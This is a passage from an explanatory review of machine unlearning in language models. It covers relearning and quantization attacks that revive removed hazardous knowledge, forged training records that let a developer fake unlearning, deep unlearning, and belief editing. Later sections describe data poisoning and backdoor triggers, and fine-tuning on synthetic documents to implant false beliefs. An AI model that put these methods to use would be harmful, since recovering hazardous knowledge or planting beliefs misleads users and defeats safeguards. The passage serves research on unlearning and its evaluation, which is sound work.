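Even when the training data leaves out the tested answers, a higher score afterward may not show that knowledge was hidden. Feng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the UK AI Security Institute wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5 on up to 500 of these and tested it on questions about different authors. Its accuracy rose significantly, although Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU and so could not have had hidden knowledge of these people. The invented biographies apparently share patterns that help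 a model guess.

Tests that use prompts instead of training can have the same problem. One of them searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer questions again. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can carry this much information:

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Choosing the right option out of four takes 2 bits, so 55% of 1,300 questions require:

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

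The string could in principle contain all the answers that the model appeared to recover, but this is unlikely because the search for it used fewer than ten questions. But Feng and colleagues also found a string that raised the score from 39.9% to 53.8% in a model that had undergone no unlearning. They found it using a copy of that model trained on the test questions.

The result also depends on the question's format. With such a string, an unlearned model picked the right letter for 53.9% of questions but wrote the right answer for only 26.3%. Hu and colleagues saw a similar difference after RMU. Further training raised the model's multiple-choice accuracy from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%, but its grade for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend testing in several formats and disclosing how much information a test may have introduced.

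Researchers can test whether the knowledge was hidden or new by giving the same further training to a model that never had it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that unlearning has lowered "no drowsiness" to 0.40, the same value as in a model retrained without trial A. Both models then train on the same articles about similar drugs.

| Probability of "no drowsiness" | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
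|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Afterwards, if the knowledge was hidden | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Afterwards, if the articles taught it | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The difference between the two models after the training measures the hidden knowledge. It is 0.30 in one case and zero in the other, although the rise from 0.40 to 0.75 is the same in both. For a fair comparison, the models need the same text, number of steps and question format. Researchers should also compare them throughout the training, because recovery can peak early and then decline.

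Hu and colleagues ran this control for the book titles. A copy of Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on TOFU recovered none of them from the same text, while the unlearned model recovered them in 20% to 40% of attempts, depending on how long the further training lasted. The control was imperfect because the copy had not been trained on TOFU's other authors either. But familiarity with the style of the biographies could hardly produce the exact title of an invented book. The percentages are rough because the test covered only ten authors, but the experiment is good evidence that unlearning had hidden some titles without removing them.

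The hazardous questions had no such control. Training on gibberish left multiple-choice accuracy at 25%, while relevant text raised it to 48%, so further training alone did not cause the recovery. However, relevant text can add new knowledge as well as restore hidden knowledge. The rise from 1.27 to 6.2 therefore shows that the ability returned quickly, but not how much of it had been hidden. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained would be a suitable comparison. Quick recovery is a problem in either case for someone worried about misuse, but for someone who has withdrawn data, only the hidden part means that unlearning fell short of retraining.

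### Similar sentences can matter more than similar topics

Relearning tests also depend on the choice of text. *BLUR* compared closely related, moderately related and unrelated text, and concluded that models recover more knowledge from text on a closer topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the larger sets of text had also given the models more training steps. They repeated the comparison with equal numbers of steps and took each model's best result. In many cases, moderately related text worked nearly as well as closely related text. For questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless mock-Latin filler did about as well.

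They suspected that the form of the sentences was more important, and tested this on Llama-2 7B with TOFU. The model had to forget the full names of certain authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other facts about those authors, such as their birthplaces, did not bring back any names. Training on questions that asked for the full names of different authors soon did.

The likely reason is that TOFU's answers repeat stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning made the phrase less likely, but reduced the probability of the name after it by a smaller amount. When the model was retrained on the same phrase with other names, the phrase became likely again and the model produced the forgotten name after it. The retraining text did not contain that name, so the model could not have learned it there.

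Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning largely prevented this. After 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded questions, the names did not return. The model also did less badly on the authors it was meant to keep, averaging 0.31 instead of 0.16.

A test that uses only text on the same topic can therefore miss hidden knowledge. After a model unlearns trial A, a report on an unrelated drug in the same standard format might bring back "no drowsiness" more easily than a magazine article about the original drug. The effect may be weaker for ordinary documents, which are less uniform than TOFU's questions.

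### Why the weights cannot prove removal

A relearning test can provide evidence that unlearning failed but can't prove that it succeeded, because some other text might still revive the knowledge. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that inspecting the weights can't prove success either, because training can reach the same weights with or without a given example.

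Each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. Suppose two examples have gradients of 1 and 5 for a single weight. Their average is 3, and so is the average of two other examples with gradients of 2 and 4. Both batches move the weight by the same amount. If someone withdraws the example with gradient 5, the developer can claim to have used the other batch.

Real gradients have one component for every weight, so the match is only approximate. Thudi and colleagues sample many batches and choose the closest, allowing a small error at each step. Some error is normal because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. By replacing every batch that contained the withdrawn example, a developer gets a plausible record of a training run that never used it but ended at the existing weights. This is called forging. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*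 (2023) describes an algorithm that forges such a record for a dataset with one example removed.

A dishonest developer could therefore claim to have unlearned the example without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a castle built from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the finished castle whose brick is in it.

They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. The developer has to show that the procedure removes an example's influence and give an outside auditor evidence that it was carried out correctly. For sharded training, the auditor could check that the developer retrained the affected model on data without the document. For approximate unlearning, an audit could confirm that the developer ran NPO, but not that NPO removes the document's influence.

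Thudi and colleagues go further and say that their result invalidates all existing approximate approaches to unlearning. That seems too strong if it means testing such models is pointless. Forging rules out a formal proof of unlearning, especially when the developer may be dishonest, but it does not explain why an unlearned model recovers an invented book title from text that omits it, when a model that never trained on the title cannot.

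### Questions about conclusions

Most of these tests concern what the withdrawn text stated. TOFU's questions about forgotten authors come from the forget set, and GPT-4 wrote the MUSE questions from excerpts of the withdrawn articles and books. The relearning tests on TOFU check for titles and names that the forget set contained. Even a multi-step question that reaches a withdrawn fact through other facts has that fact as its answer.

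For trial A, tests like these would cover the finding about drowsiness but not the advice to drivers. A model that had unlearned the finding but kept the advice could therefore pass all of them, including a relearning test. TOFU is especially unlikely to reveal this failure, because its fictional authors are unconnected and little follows from the facts about them. Detecting it would require questions whose answers are not stated in the forget set, and a retrained model to show which of those answers should change.

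## Can a forgotten fact be worked out again from what the model still knows?

Suppose unlearning removes "the drug causes no drowsiness" so completely that no relearning test can recover it. The model can still deduce that claim if it still knows that trial B also found patients' reactions were no slower than usual. Deep unlearning means removing a fact along with enough related facts to block every such deduction.

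Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave the idea a formal definition. In their main example, a model has to forget that Camila's child is Wyatt, but it also knows two other facts:

- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier.

A rule connects them to the forgotten fact:

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

If X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. Anyone who gets the first two facts from the model can therefore deduce the third.

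Let K be the facts that the model knows and R the available rules. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that the rules can derive from it, however many steps this takes. If unlearning removes a set of facts U, it has deeply unlearned the target k when

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

The definition treats every rule as certain, but the family rule can fail because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. Even so, a probable inference may harm someone who wants to keep a family relationship private.

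### How many facts have to go?

To prevent the deduction that Camila is Wyatt's mother, it is enough to remove that target fact and either the fact of her marriage or the fact of who Wyatt's father is. Each choice gives a minimal deep unlearning set, meaning that restoring any one of its facts would make the target available again. Facts about other relatives can provide more ways to deduce the target. For example, it also follows if the model retains the facts that Wyatt has a sister and that the sister's mother is Camila. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts in their dataset, and removing a single fact could require removing more than ten others.

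An unlearning method may aim to remove any of these minimal sets, so Wu and colleagues score it against the one it comes closest to removing. Recall is the share of that set that the model has lost, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that it has kept. Finding the closest set is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Wu and colleagues instead generate many minimal sets at random and use the closest of those.

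Researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and wrote 48 rules about families. After training four models on these facts, they tried to make each model forget 55 of the relationships, one at a time, using gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and the Harry Potter method. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model.

Gradient ascent on Llama-2 7B came closest. When recall was at least 0.8, accuracy averaged 0.77, so removing one relationship made the model lose roughly 160 of its 700 facts, mostly other family relationships. The same method could remove the target alone with little loss, so the difficulty was in removing the facts that supported it.

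Even a recall of 0.8 is a lenient goal, because the target can still be deduced if the model keeps at least one fact from every minimal set. Only a recall of 1 blocks the deduction completely.

### Facts that merely suggest one another

Outside invented families, few facts follow from others by strict rules. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore asked whether a capable judge could infer a forgotten fact from what the model still believed. They took 200 target facts for each of two models, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, from a database built largely on Wikipedia, and proceeded as follows:

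1. After unlearning a target, they asked the model whether related statements were true, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as possible answers.
2. They kept the statements that it affirmed with enough confidence, after adjusting its probabilities to match how often it was right.
3. They joined these statements into chains of up to three steps between the target's subject and its object.
4. OpenAI's o4-mini rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the chains supported the target, without using its own knowledge.

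The effectiveness score is the average fractional fall in this rating after unlearning. A score of 1 means the target can no longer be inferred, and 0 means unlearning made no difference. In most runs, the score was at least 20% lower when the related facts were included than when the target was tested alone, and in more than half it was over 30% lower.

Some of these percentages exaggerate the problem because the scores were already low. When Llama-3 8B unlearned facts written as ordinary sentences, no method scored above about 0.21 even on the target alone. The runs where unlearning had worked fairly well are more informative. When NPO was applied to Llama-3 8B through an adapter, its score fell from 0.690 to 0.585, and 94% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts were unchanged. On Qwen2.5 7B, the score for a method that combines gradient ascent with training on retained facts fell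 from 0.702 to 0.534.

The inferences vary in strength. In one case, a model had apparently forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but the judge could still infer this because the model associated the firm with the company that owns the building. That is a good clue, but an architect can be known for working with a company without having designed all its buildings. Wei and colleagues count such clues deliberately, since someone trying to recover a secret would use them too. They also found that unlearning looked more effective when they ignored the model's lower-confidence statements, so those statements can also help someone recover forgotten facts.

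A judge that knows the answer may find weak clues more convincing than it should. Wei and colleagues read the judge's explanations for 50 targets and found no use of outside knowledge. Its ratings also broadly agreed with those of three doctoral students. These checks make the judge reasonably credible, although its explanations may omit some of what influenced its ratings.

### Cutting the routes back to a fact

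Once a developer has found the supporting facts, the simplest response is to unlearn them all. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to remove fewer. Their method, DUMIC, has three stages:

1. **Search.** Starting from the target's subject, the program asks the model for related facts, then for facts related to those, until it reaches the target's object. It also decodes the activations in the model's middle layers to find names that the model did not mention in its answers.
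2. **Selection.** A second language model checks whether each chain really supports the target. The program then drops chains containing any fact that the original model does not know with enough confidence.
3. **Cutting.** The program chooses facts that together break every remaining chain, at the lowest total cost. The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. This is a minimum cut, a standard problem in graph theory that computers can solve quickly.

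One of the paper's examples is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. Suppose the search finds the following supports (the confidence values are invented).

| Supporting fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Ron's father is Arthur | 0.95 |
| Ron's mother is Molly | 0.95 |
| Ron's brother is Fred | 0.90 |
| Fred's father is Arthur | 0.90 |
| Ginny's father is Arthur | 0.70 |
| Ginny's mother is Molly | 0.60 |

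Ron is connected to Ginny through Arthur, through Molly, and through Fred and then Arthur. Removing the last two facts in the table breaks all three connections with a total penalty of 1.30, while removing everything would have a penalty of 5.00. The solution with the lowest penalty therefore makes the model forget who Ginny's parents are.

The minimum cut resembles epistemic entrenchment in the AGM theory, because both tend to remove the beliefs held least firmly. But entrenchment only ranks beliefs, while the minimum cut adds up their confidences. Suppose three chains share a fact with confidence 0.9, and each also depends on a separate fact with confidence 0.4. Removing the less entrenched fact in each chain would remove the three weaker facts. The minimum cut would remove the shared fact instead, because its confidence of 0.9 is less than the weaker facts' total of 1.2. Neither approach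 accounts for how useful a fact is, and a model may assign high confidence to a trivial one.

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books for each of two models. They chose the known facts with the most supporting chains. For Gemma 4 31B, NPO with a retain loss gave these results:

| Facts unlearned | Number of facts | Effectiveness | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
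|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Targets and all supports found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |

Unlearning every support broke almost all the chains, but it also changed about four-fifths of the model's answers about neighbouring facts. With plain gradient ascent, the same forget set gave a perfect effectiveness score but a reasoning score of zero. That model could no longer solve problems by writing out the steps. Its score on MMLU, where it only had to rank the given answers, fell only from 0.760 to 0.738. The minimum cut did much less damage, but it left many chains intact.

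Effectiveness covers only the supporting chains, so unlearning the targets alone raises it only by damaging other facts about the same characters. A chain counts as broken if the model answers any question about its facts wrongly or chooses "Unknown", so the score does not distinguish facts that have been removed from facts that are only hidden. Because the score for neighbouring answers excludes the supporting facts, forgetting who Ginny's parents are would not count as damage.

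Some of DUMIC's advantage also came from training on more examples. On Qwen3.5-27B, NPO with a retain loss scored 0.555 when it unlearned only the 100 targets and 0.883 with the minimum cut. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only set to match the minimum cut's 236 examples, it scored 0.716. About half of the improvement came from the larger forget set, and the rest from the choice of supporting facts.

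The search is fast enough to be practical, taking 80 seconds per target on Qwen3.5-27B and 158 on Gemma. Its main limitation is that it misses chains. On Gemma, searching only the names in the model's answers found supports for 76% of targets, and decoding the middle layers raised this to 93%. Even then, the search kept 1,376 valid chains, whereas a search of a reference database built from the books found 2,794. A cut may not block the chains that the search missed.

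Larger requests are harder still. On Qwen3.5-27B, average effectiveness across five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search found fewer of the supporting chains for the additional targets. The method does not yet look ready for requests to forget a person or a book, which could easily involve more than 200 facts.

### Indirect questions

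Other tests leave the chains in place and ask the unlearned model questions that require several steps. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) made Llama-3.1 8B forget well-known people such as Stephen King. A direct question might be "Who wrote *The Shining*?", and a two-step version might be "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" The researchers generated such questions from what the original model knew about each person. *GONE* (2026) builds chains of two and three facts to test for deep unlearning.

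Across 12 unlearning methods, the unlearned models averaged 20.1% correct answers on direct questions, 27.0% on two-step questions and 33.9% on three-step questions. Unlearning reversed the order of difficulty, since the original model did worst on three-step questions, with 84.1% correct compared with 98.6% on direct questions.

Knowing that Jack Torrance is in *The Shining* does not reveal who wrote it. To answer the two-step question, a model must still connect the book with King, or Torrance with King directly, and unlearning was supposed to remove both connections. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model deduced the author from facts it was meant to keep. These tests are better at finding hidden knowledge than at measuring deduction.

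Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning disrupts the layers that answer direct questions but misses those that finish answering longer ones. They decoded the original model's activations and found that it usually identified a book's author in its middle layers when asked directly. For a two-step question, it identified the book in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. When they prompted the unlearned models to solve two-step questions one step at a time, accuracy hardly changed, at 26.9%. Once a model has written down the book's title, only a direct question remains, so one might expect accuracy to fall towards the 20.1% for direct questions.

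In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared direct questions with six forms of multi-step reasoning, using six unlearning methods on three models. Chains of facts like those in *The Unlearning Mirage* revealed more than direct questions in only 10 of the 18 combinations of model and method. This may be because unlearning can damage a model's ability to reason, which makes multi-step questions harder even if the model has kept the fact.

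How much accuracy fell after unlearning depended strongly on the logical form of the question. On Llama-3.1 8B, NPO reduced accuracy by 71.9% for direct questions and 60.6% for chains, but by only 31.4% for questions that require eliminating the alternatives and 26.8% for questions that reason backwards from a false consequence to a false premise. One method improved accuracy on the backward questions by 43.9%. A developer who tests only direct questions and simple chains could therefore miss most of the knowledge that remains.

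Qian and colleagues also recovered answers by quantization, which rounds a model's weights so that it needs less memory. After NPO on Llama-3.1 8B, rounding restored about 82% of the apparently forgotten answers, for both direct and multi-step questions. The training text in relearning tests may teach the model the answer, but rounding adds no information about the forgotten facts. Many unlearning methods change each weight so slightly that rounding can undo the change.

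### Second thoughts and written reasoning

An ordinary conversation can have a similar effect. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) gave unlearned models multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, then asked them to reconsider their answers without saying whether those answers were right. In a separate test, they told the model when its first answer was wrong and made it choose from the other three. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3 8B.

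| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | Second choice after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 25.7 | 48.0 | 66.8 |
| NPO with retain loss | 25.4 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 |

Guessing would give 25% in the first two columns and 33.3% in the last. After gradient ascent or NPO, asking the model to think again restored more than half of the lost accuracy. The first answers may have understated what the models still knew. Several unlearned models scored exactly 24.90%, which could happen if they chose the same letter every time. Asking again could break that pattern and reveal the remaining knowledge.

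RMU held up in both tests. Pan and Wang attribute this more to rigidity than to removal, because the RMU model changed its answer in only 17.6% of cases when told that it was wrong. But rigidity does not fully explain the last column, where the model had to choose a different answer and did little better than guessing. It seems that whatever knowledge is left after RMU can't be recovered through conversation, although Hu and colleagues recovered some of it on multiple-choice questions by training the model further.

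A reasoning model could also work out a forgotten fact in its reasoning trace, the intermediate steps it generates before its final answer. A model that has unlearned "no drowsiness" could use its trace to combine trial B's reaction times with the general fact that sedating drugs slow reactions, even if the user mentioned neither. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) describes several studies from 2025 in which unlearning the final answers left forgotten content in the traces, but warns that such measurements can be confounded. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) aims to remove information from both the traces and the answers while preserving the ability to reason. *REDaCT* (2026) has a similar goal, which explicitly includes preventing a model from reconstructing forgotten information indirectly through its traces.

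That goal is hard to meet in full. A developer can train a model not to write down a particular deduction, but if the model keeps the premises and the ability to reason, it may reach the same conclusion by other steps. Removing the premises or the ability to reason harms uses unrelated to the forgotten fact.

### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

A user can also reintroduce a removed concept by defining it in terms the model still knows. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still knows what "cat", "big" and "striped" mean, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and then ask questions about it. To prevent this, the developer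 would have to remove "striped" as well, and the model would no longer understand zebras.

Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and point out that it works even after exact unlearning. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained had the same ability. To prevent a model from helping with a dangerous task, a developer therefore also has to filter its inputs and outputs. Such filters have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on context the filter lacks.

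For other purposes, a model should still be able to read a document withdrawn from its training data when a user supplies it. A doctor might paste in the retracted report of trial A and ask which of its claims other studies support. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that leading unlearning methods often damage this ability, even when the prompt contains the correct answer. It modified several methods so that models could still use information from the prompt, and the models forgot roughly as well as before.

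### Does withdrawal require forgetting true facts?

Deep unlearning deliberately removes facts that nobody has asked the model to forget. Camila may want the model to forget her child, but the identity of Wyatt's father is also a fact about Wyatt and Xavier, who have made no request. Because DUMIC prioritizes removing facts in which the model has little confidence, the facts lost may tend to be about people who have had little written about them.

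Under the retraining standard, it is a mistake to remove retained facts that imply the forgotten one. If documents in the retain set state who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is, a retrained model will learn both facts and may infer how Camila and Wyatt are related. Losing either fact moves an unlearned model further from the retrained model. Deep unlearning therefore has a different aim from data removal, and a high score for it can mean that a method has removed too much.

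Studies of indirect questions sometimes combine the two aims. Shah and colleagues require an unlearned model to behave as if it had never seen the forget set, and conclude that it should be unable to name the author of *The Shining*. That follows only if nothing else in the training data names him, which is unlikely for such a famous book. Their test is appropriate when the aim is to remove a person as a concept, but not when it is to withdraw a few documents about that person.

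The case for deep unlearning is stronger when the aim is secrecy. If Carlos wants nobody to know that he will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, removing that fact does little good while it can still be worked out from the model's information about the party and Susan's address. But removing the address would help only if people could not easily find it elsewhere, since anyone who learned about the party could otherwise look it up and reach the same conclusion. It would also prevent the model from answering legitimate questions about where Susan lives. A filter that stops the model from revealing Carlos's movements would be less destructive, though less secure if someone obtained the weights.

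The objection seems decisive for a retracted trial. Removing the reaction times from trial B would make the model worse informed and punish trial B's honest investigators for the fraud in trial A.

However, a supporting fact does have to be removed if the model inferred it from the forgotten finding. From trial A's finding, the model inferred that drivers may take the drug. If it has stored that advice separately, it can use the advice to infer the finding again. Drivers should avoid drugs that cause drowsiness, so if they may take this one, it presumably causes none. The advice would then support the finding it came from, even though it has no evidence of its own.

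DUMIC might find both this chain and the one through trial B. If the model assigns higher confidence to the general principles than to the particular facts about the drug, the minimum cut will correctly remove the advice, but it will also remove the reaction times, which are good evidence. The model's confidence can't be used to tell the two cases apart, because the difference depends on where each fact came from.

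## Does removing a source also remove the conclusions drawn from it?

Deep unlearning addresses the facts that could be used to deduce a removed fact. The reverse problem is whether removing a fact also removes the conclusions the model drew from it. The advice to drivers is most likely to survive if the model formed it during training and stored it separately, rather than working it out each time someone asks.

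### Conclusions that no document states

Language models can infer a fact from training documents that each contain only a small clue to it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) code names such as "City 50337". The documents gave only distances and directions between the coded cities and known cities at least 2,000 km away, such as 16,900 km from City 50337 to Sydney. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 documents per coded city.

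The models then answered questions with none of these documents in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. They named the right city 56% of the time. When asked which food was common there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. No training document mentioned food or named the hidden city.

Treutlein and colleagues doubt that the models stored only the distances and combined them when asked, because GPT-3.5 failed at the task when they put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. If a model can't identify the city with the distances in its prompt, it probably can't do so by recalling them. The comparison is uneven because training used many more documents, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 barely helped. It therefore seems likely that the models reached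 the conclusion during training, in which case it could remain after its sources are removed.

Such a conclusion need not depend on any particular document. In another task, models trained on individual coin flips had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Using the models' probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin each model had trained on for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4. Withdrawing one flip should hardly change a model's estimate, but withdrawing all of them should remove it.

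The ability was unreliable. The models failed to learn some simple arithmetic functions, and the datasets were much narrower than ordinary training data, where irrelevant documents surround the clues. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Both models are now several generations old, so current models may well infer more.

### How far an implanted claim spreads

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how much a claim affects related judgments after a model has learned it. For each of 24 false claims, they used a language model to write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages that treated the claim as true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the documents for one claim at a time, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

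One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In the tests, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Except for claims that contradicted basic science or history, the models' answers tended to fit the false claim. A false law of gravity even affected estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

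Some of these consequences may have been in the training documents, which were based on a long description of a world where the claim was true, including some of the claim's implications. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a trained claim spreads widely than that the model inferred every consequence itself.

Slocum and colleagues also tried something like the debriefing used in the self-assessment experiments. They told the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly weakened the claims. Unlike a retraction notice, the warning didn't identify the false claim. Having another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer also made little difference.

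The model gave up claims much more easily when it had only read them in a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept claims listed in their prompts, which made them hold the claims more firmly than prompting alone did. They still gave up these claims more easily in an argument than models did with claims learned from synthetic documents.

### When a fact changes but its consequences do not

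Model editing is closer to removal than the work of Slocum and colleagues, who studied how claims enter a model. It changes a single fact in a trained model, usually through a few training steps or a calculated change to selected weights. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, if an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Leading editing methods often failed to make these further changes.

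To test conclusions that are only probable, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, built an artificial world in which they could calculate how much each conclusion should change. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people and places, and made some properties depend on others. A person's school, for instance, affected their likely occupation. They trained a model with 83 million weights on this text and compared it with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which calculated occupations as follows:

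P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person)

The sum covers all schools, and the probabilities on the right come from counting sentences in the text. The reasoner treats an edit as more occurrences of the new sentence. Hase and colleagues made 5,000 edits and separately examined the ones that should have changed the answer to a dependent question.

| | Edited fact | Dependent fact |
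|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the ideal, before editing | 90% | 97% |
| Answers matching the ideal, after editing | 100% | 1% |
| Average error in probability, before editing | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Average error in probability, after editing | 0.04 | 0.59 |

In one case, the edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university. That should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model kept the old answer.

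The 1% figure exaggerates this apparent failure to drop a conclusion that has lost its support, because the training text also stated people's occupations directly. The ideal reasoner ignores those statements and predicts the occupation from the school alone, which is correct in the artificial world, where the school determines how often each occupation appears. In ordinary life, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer would have good reason to keep believing it after learning that she went to a different university.

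An edit also differs from a withdrawal because it replaces one fact with another. In AGM theory, an edit is a revision, whereas withdrawing trial A requires a contraction. Hase and colleagues point out that it is often unclear what a model should believe after it gives up a belief. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many possible addresses and little reason to prefer any of them.

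Hase and colleagues list this as one of twelve open problems. Five are about what an edit should achieve, three about how to test it, and four about whether language models have beliefs that can be edited at all. Retraining avoids some of these problems when the aim is to withdraw data. For example, Hase and colleagues doubt that people can reliably label how much one fact should change the probability of another, such as how much being a vertebrate should change the probability that a new species is venomous. Nobody has to make that judgment for a withdrawn document, because the retrained model's answers provide the target.

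Other problems on the list apply to unlearning too. An edit is usually a sentence with no source or explanation, so it can't convey that trial A's investigators made up patients. The training data is static, so models never practise revising what they have learned. Hase and colleagues see no reason why a few more steps of ordinary training should make a model revise its beliefs rationally. They add that an agent shouldn't spend all its effort keeping its beliefs coherent, much as Harman argued about people.

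They also acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Slocum and colleagues applied a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, to a model more than 800 times as large, and the edits still did not carry over reliably to related tasks. Work on the problem continues. ChainEdit uses logical rules to update the facts that follow from an edit, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adjusts neighbouring facts together with the edited one.

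The contrast between editing and synthetic documents suggests why unlearning might leave conclusions in place. Slocum and colleagues found that claims spread widely mainly because the training documents were varied. Approximate unlearning is more like an edit, since it usually consists of a short run of updates on a narrow set of texts, so it may reach only a small part of what the model learned from the source. Rewording the forget set made the removal of names in TOFU more durable. It might also help remove conclusions, but this is a guess.

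### Unlearning poisoned examples

Poisoned data provides a partial test of whether unlearning removes downstream effects, because the effect an attacker wants does not have to appear in the poisoned examples. *Delta-Influence* (2024), a study of image classifiers, includes an attack called Witches' Brew. Every poisoned picture keeps its correct label, but training on these pictures makes the model misclassify a different picture.

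Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) found in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that unlearning poisoned examples often leaves the effects of the poison in the model. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on an image classifier and found that success varied considerably with the type of attack and its setting. One method preserved the classifier's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabeled pictures but not when unlearning 5,000.

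*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) used gradient ascent on roughly 1,000 poisoned examples in models that summarise text. The method took small steps and stopped early if the summaries got noticeably worse. A score for word overlap with good summaries fell by less than 0.006, so the method did little damage to summary quality. But a model could score just as well with the poison's effect intact, because the score measures only the quality of the summaries.

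Developers often find only some of the poisoned training data. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that even retraining without the examples found then fails, because the rest are still in the retain set. Their method tries to remove the trigger using only the examples found, which is closer to removing a concept than to removing data. It reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with an earlier method.

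Most of these experiments used image classifiers, and a trigger is an association that someone planted, whereas the advice to drivers follows from a finding and some general knowledge. The results are therefore only weak evidence about conclusions that a language model draws for itself.

Paul and colleagues' work on retracted papers is closer to the drug example. They also tested 127 claims from medical papers, again unlearning one set of questions and asking another set about the same claims. GradDiff reduced OLMo-3 7B's share of exactly correct answers from 79% to 36% on the unlearned questions, but only from 66% to 61% on the others. For the retracted papers, a score that measures forgetting relative to a reference model was 3.53 for the unlearned questions and 0.15 for the others.

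Both sets of questions were about the same claims, so these tests didn't cover conclusions drawn from those claims. But if unlearning barely affects the answers to other questions about the same claim, it seems unlikely to remove a separately stored conclusion drawn from it.

The result may be different when a model reaches a conclusion while answering. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) made models unlearn a single step of their written reasoning and then reason about the question again. In one example, a single round of unlearning moved all the probability from the original answer to two others, and the new reasoning argued against the original answer. The new reasoning supported a different answer in most of the cases examined, but this is not an overall success rate, because the examined cases were ones where unlearning had already changed the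 model's direct answer. Still, the results show that removing a premise can change a conclusion if the model has yet to work it out.

### Why damage to nearby topics is not retraction

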